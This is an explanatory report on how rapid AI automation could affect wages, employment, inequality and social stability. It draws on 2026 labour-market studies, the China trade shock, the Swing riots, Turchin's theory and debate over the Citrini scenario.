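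Thompson also expects people to keep paying for things because other people made them. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to 1 per cent 200 years later, but new kinds of work replaced the old. Restrepo agrees that some work may stay human, such as live performance and hospitality, but assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Wages in that work could then never exceed the cost of a machine that does it well enough to replace a person.

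If audiences specifically want a human performer, more computing power can't supply one. Spending could then shift towards human work as everything else became cheap, and labour's share of income might not fall. Trammell and Patel accept this, and say their argument requires people to treat the machine version as a fairly close substitute. There is still little evidence on whether people will. Thompson mentions the low App Store ranking of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made videos, but we can infer little from it about what people will want when AI is much better.

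### Companies and countries with the best AI

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap a given delay creates. If AI capability doubles every year, a company six months behind the leader has AI about 70 per cent as capable as the leader's. If capability doubles every month, that company's AI is less than 2 per cent as capable.

The leading AI company may not keep most of the benefits of automation. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who moved goods on them, not to the railways' owners. Whether AI's gains are shared as widely depends on the leading company selling access to its best models. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for themselves.

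Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel, citing Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that this advantage disappears when capital can replace labour. A large workforce would then give investors little reason to build in a country, and incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

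Natural resources would help only some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, but payments for natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### Winners and losers among workers

Before AI can do every job, it will do some jobs much better than others. Workers whose skills it can't yet replace may become scarce and well paid, while others may find that their years of training have lost value. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI will improve fastest at the narrow skills that help AI research. In that case, programmers could be affected long before nurses or builders.

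In Restrepo's model, how suddenly automation affects workers depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is, companies automate a task only when they can spare the chips, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful, companies automate a task as soon as AI learns to do it, and wages can drop suddenly. An intelligence explosion could start with gradual changes, because chips would be scarce, and then bring sudden ones as better software let each chip do more.

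*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that 11 million Americans might have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on the pace of automation and its effect on demand for workers. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two fifths. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, so a faster change would leave more of them without suitable work while they retrain.

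### The employment evidence from 2026

The most detailed American evidence covers young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

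Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. Companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other jobs.

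Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken that explanation. The gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved when they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, a national survey showed a gap of only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

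Other results are more consistent with AI as a cause. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19 per cent is not an estimate of its effect. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain.

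A broader estimate comes from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a report from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. It finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the main reason is that companies aren't hiring. Irwin and Brown say that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

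The number of missing jobs depends heavily on which past employment trend researchers extend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, gets about twice as many in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by assuming that employment would have kept growing at its 2015–19 rate of 1.9 per cent a year. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other causes.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite of the payroll study. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 where people used AI most. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant change. Because the study looked at whole occupations, it could have missed a fall in hiring among young workers.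 Edlich and Slok attribute the slower wage growth to AI, but other changes that affected the same occupations after 2023 could also have caused it.

Companies seem to be producing more with fewer office workers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing after November 2022 while their employment fell 1.9 per cent. This moves income from workers to owners only if total pay in those industries has grown more slowly than output, and employment figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it has.

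## Whether fast change and rising inequality together would disrupt society

A fall in office hiring is a long way from social upheaval. The argument that AI could disrupt society as a whole depends on several problems arriving together:

1. AI displaces workers faster than they can move into other work.
2. Most of the gains go to a small number of owners.
3. Governments and other institutions respond late.
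4. Each problem makes the others worse. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, which moves more income to owners. Rich owners can then use their money to resist the taxes that would pay for income support, and without support more of the job losses become permanent.

Parts of this argument are old. Marx, Keynes and the economist Wassily Leontief expected technological unemployment to cause instability. The best-known recent version is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Quartz lists labour market upheaval and concentration of wealth among the essay's main risks. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei warns of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026)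 quotes his doubt that social and political systems are ready. Amodei's company sells the technology he is warning about, which gives him inside knowledge but also a reason to believe it will be powerful.

### Why the speed of change matters

Suppose AI eliminates the occupations of 20 per cent of workers. If this takes 40 years, 0.5 per cent of the workforce has to leave those occupations each year, compared with 4 per cent if it takes 5 years.

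When careers last 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year and young people replace them. Young people can choose growing occupations without giving up an existing career, so an economy can absorb slow change without forcing anyone to switch occupations. If the change affects 4 per cent of jobs a year, there aren't enough retirements to absorb it, and some workers have to switch.

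The problem is worse than this comparison suggests, because most retirements happen in occupations that aren't shrinking. The table assumes that workers' ages are evenly spread and that nobody new joins the disappearing occupations.

| Time the occupations take to disappear | Workforce leaving them each year | Workforce retiring from them in total | Workforce that must change mid-career |
|---|---|---|---|
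| 40 years | 0.5% | 20% | none |
| 20 years | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 5 years | 4% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

McKinsey estimates that 11 million Americans, about 7 per cent of the workforce, might have to change occupation within a decade. An intelligence explosion could increase that number and shorten the time available. Economists have studied in detail how well people coped in one recent case of forced occupational change.

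### What happened after the China trade shock

Between 2000 and 2007, competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States. That was only about 0.2 per cent of American jobs a year, but the losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) followed the affected places and workers until 2019.

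By 2013, new work in shops, hospitals, schools and restaurants had replaced the manufacturing jobs these places lost. But about two thirds of the overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third of work, and *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) finds that almost all the recovery in job numbers came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs.

Most of the original workers stayed where they were, although economists had expected them to move to areas with more work. They became less likely to move than similar workers elsewhere. Most remained in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly. The best-paid third had almost caught up by 2019, while many in the lowest-paid third had lost their jobs. The adjustment therefore took about a generation, as the rate of retirement would suggest, even though the shock was small compared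 with the whole economy.

Cheaper imports benefited consumers everywhere, but they didn't make up for the losses in the worst-hit areas. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that many local areas ended up with lower average real incomes, even on generous estimates of consumers' gains. Deaths from drug overdoses rose in the affected areas, and voters there became more likely to elect right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats. Nationalist parties gained in similar parts of Europe.

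This strongly supports the first premise. It also gives some support to the third, because most of these workers never recovered even though governments had years to help them. But the political effects came through ordinary elections, which changed who was in power and left governments able to function.

Adjusting to AI could be easier or harder than adjusting to the decline of manufacturing. Office workers usually have more education than factory workers and live in cities with many kinds of employer, but moving to another city doesn't help if AI replaces the same job in every city. A drop in the number of young people entering manufacturing accounted for 56 per cent of its long-term decline. Similarly, American payroll data show that companies have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people.

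### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In 1830, English farm workers began burning barns and smashing machines in the "Captain Swing" riots. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

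Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, so parishes with machines were nearly twice as likely to have a riot even though their unemployment was only slightly higher.

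Farmers might have avoided buying threshing machines where they feared riots, or some other factor might have led the same parishes both to adopt machines and to riot. To account for these possibilities, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with soil better suited to wheat had more riots.

This is convincing evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, but the size of the effect is unclear. A simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the soil method gives more than 6. Incomplete records may explain part of the gap. Caprettini and Voth found about 600 machines from 1800 to 1829, but rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830.

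The machines were also only one cause of the riots. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached the countryside. Parishes near industrial towns had fewer riots, probably because labourers could find other work there. The machines caused more unrest where landowners had enclosed common land, leaving labourers to live on wages alone. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth concluded that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs.

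The government sent in the army, and courts passed 252 death sentences. A period of political reform followed. Job losses on this scale caused serious violence among people who were already poor but didn't bring down the state.

### Turchin's theory of surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who studies history mathematically, thinks that unemployed labourers are rarely enough to cause a crisis. In his theory, which builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions, instability rises when three things coincide: ordinary people's living standards stagnate, the state runs short of money and trust, and more people expect powerful positions than there are positions to fill. Turchin calls the last condition elite overproduction, and says that some of those who miss out then organise the discontented majority against the government.

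Turchin multiplies measures of the three pressures to get an index of political stress. If each measure rises by half, the index grows to about 3.4 times its original value (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Multiplying them makes precise the claim that each pressure makes the others worse. AI could raise the second pressure by reducing tax revenue from wages, and the third by replacing lawyers, analysts and other graduates as they start their careers.

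In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow and peak around 2020. The United States then had mass protests in 2020 and an attack on the Capitol in January 2021. This is a respectable forecast, but "instability" covers many possible events, and the pandemic contributed to the unrest. The prediction was partly based on a 50-year cycle of American political violence with only three earlier peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

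Historians object that Turchin turns patchy records into numbers and fits general laws to societies with little in common. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper he had co-written on the history of religion, after critics showed that it had treated missing records as evidence that a belief was absent. The paper used the kind of historical database he relies on, though it wasn't about unrest. The link between inequality and violence is also disputed. In a 2003 study, James Fearon and David Laitin found that civil wars since 1945 were no more likely in countries with more unequal incomes.

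Turchin's theory gives a plausible reason to worry about unemployed graduates in particular. But it is too flexible, and based on too few cases, to show how likely AI is to cause a crisis.

### Ford's argument that job losses would stop AI progress

Mass job losses could also hurt the economy by reducing what people can buy. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford pointed out that the workers losing their wages would also be the customers for most of what companies sell. He thought companies could automate most routine jobs with technology much less advanced than an intelligence explosion would need. Mass unemployment would therefore come before any intelligence explosion, consumer spending would collapse, and companies would no longer have a reason to invest in more advanced AI.

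Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, works out when such a collapse could happen. In Imas, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. People also do some baseline spending that doesn't depend on their current income. If companies produce only what people buy, then

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

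- Before AI, workers get 60 per cent of income, so people on average spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each extra dollar. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.
- Afterwards, workers get only 5 per cent, and people spend 0.235 of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise baseline spending slightly, to 40, so output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

Output has nearly halved, even though the economy could produce far more than before. This result depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If baseline spending rose to 57 instead of 40, output would fall only if workers' share of income dropped below about 33 per cent.

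The calculation also leaves out what owners do with the money they save. If they invest it in factories and data centres, that spending replaces consumption. Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to keep output from falling, which would be hard if companies expected few customers. But he thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely, because labour's share will probably fall less, owners will find new things to want, and governments will act before output falls that far.

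Even if automation did reduce total spending, each company could still have a reason to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which companies share the loss of demand. Suppose AI replaces a worker who earns $100,000, and the industry's customers then spend $35,000 less. With ten equal companies, the one that cut the job loses only $3,500 of sales. If the AI costs $80,000, that company saves $20,000 and gains $16,500 overall, while the industry as a whole loses $15,000. Automating is still each company's best choice even if they all foresee this.

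In this model, a universal basic income would protect living standards but leave companies' incentive to automate unchanged. Only a tax on automation equal to the sales other companies lose, $31,500 in this example, would correct that incentive. The basic version of the model covers one industry and assumes owners spend nothing on its products. In a whole economy, some of the missing demand would reappear in other industries, so the loss would be smaller.

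Ford was therefore probably wrong that falling demand would remove the reason to automate. Falling demand could still slow AI progress by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. The effect would be larger if progress depended on buying ever more computing power than if better software alone could sustain it.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, spend the savings on more AI and then replace more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the American stock market falls 38 per cent. Well-paid borrowers stop repaying their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts. For a time, output keeps rising in official statistics but never reaches consumers, which the memo calls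 "ghost GDP".

The writers called it a scenario and not a prediction, but it contributed to a real fall in share prices. Economists and financial firms quickly raised several objections:

- **Income.** Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody. If workers' share of income falls from 56 to 46 per cent, the rest goes to owners, who spend or invest it.
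- **Prices.** The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that AI companies can't earn enormous revenue unless somebody buys what AI produces. Prices would have to fall until most people could afford a great deal of it.
- **The cost of computing.** Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the trading firm's argument that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power. Once AI costs more than a person for a task, companies stop replacing people.
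- **Speed.** In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the economist Anil Kashyap says that large organisations can't change nearly as fast as the scenario requires.

Albrecht's objection rules out ghost GDP, because output can't keep rising while every kind of spending falls, but a slump is still possible. If the economy could produce 100 units and people want to buy only 90, companies may cut production to 90. Every dollar of output is still somebody's income, but output and income are both lower. Cowen's objection depends on prices and interest rates adjusting quickly enough to prevent that drop.

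Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI could cause a slump if governments and central banks do nothing. Automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save more. Companies expect weaker sales and invest less, so output falls even though productivity has risen. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but it faces two problems. At first, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend.

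A crisis like Citrini's would therefore need both very fast automation and a severe failure of economic policy. This makes it unlikely, but it could still happen if institutions respond late, as the third premise claims.

Society could be disrupted even without an economic slump. Lichtenberg points to the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Consumer demand didn't collapse, but many workers waited decades to benefit from the Industrial Revolution.

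### Why society might adapt

Slow adoption would help most, because each extra decade lets more people retire from shrinking occupations. If AI improves rapidly in laboratories but takes 20 years to spread, only half of the workers in the earlier example have to change occupations mid-career.

New jobs would also help. Albrecht gives an example in which AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. To provide the care a person gives in an hour, AI would have to give up coding that would take a person ten hours. The person would give up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for people to provide the care even though AI is better at it. People would therefore still have useful work as long as AI's time was scarce, but the work might not pay enough to live on, because the falling cost of AI would limit what employers would pay them.

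History gives some support for optimism. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The number of tellers fell later, when customers began banking by phone, so a technology's first effect on jobs may not last.

Economic growth could also pay for redistribution. Suppose total income rises from 100 to 150 while workers' income falls from 60 to 48, so owners' income rises from 40 to 102. A transfer of 12 would restore workers to their old income and leave owners with 90, more than twice what they had before. A tax of just under 12 per cent on owners' income would fund the transfer, though it could discourage some investment.

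Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's does with oil money. Amodei, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that companies might eventually keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. In the meantime, he wants AI companies to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff. Continued pay depends more on owners' generosity than a public fund does, because a company can stop paying when profits fall, whereas the fund gives people a legal claim.

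It is much less certain that governments would redistribute in time than that they could afford to. The China trade shock is a discouraging precedent, because the United States could have compensated the workers who lost out but largely didn't. The pandemic is a more encouraging one, since the United States sent money to most households within weeks in 2020. But that emergency was obvious to everyone, and the payments were temporary. A permanent transfer would need support from the owners who paid for it or from enough voters to overrule them.

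### Political resistance as a brake

If people expect to lose from AI, they may try to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. In an early example, developers have cancelled American data-centre projects because of local opposition. Many opponents object to noise, water use or electricity prices, so resistance can arise before mass unemployment.

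So far, opposition has probably had little effect on total computing power. Suppose a company's computing power would otherwise triple every year, and opposition blocks a tenth of its planned expansion. Its computing power then grows 2.8-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes three to four months longer. If opponents blocked half the expansion, the delay would be about two and a half years. Companies could avoid some of that delay by building in other states or countries.

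The Swing riots suggest that resistance to new technology can outlast the protests. An earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. But threshing machines were near the workers they replaced, whereas an AI system can replace workers from a data centre on another continent, so a local protest is less likely to protect local jobs. National laws could protect jobs better, particularly if several countries agreed on them.

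Resistance could also come too late to prevent the disruption that causes it. Farmers began adopting threshing machines faster after 1810, but the riots didn't start until 1830. If AI eliminated jobs within five years, a political reaction that took 20 years would do little for the people who had lost them. Opposition to data centres has developed much faster, partly because people can see a data centre being built before the AI it will run replaces any workers.
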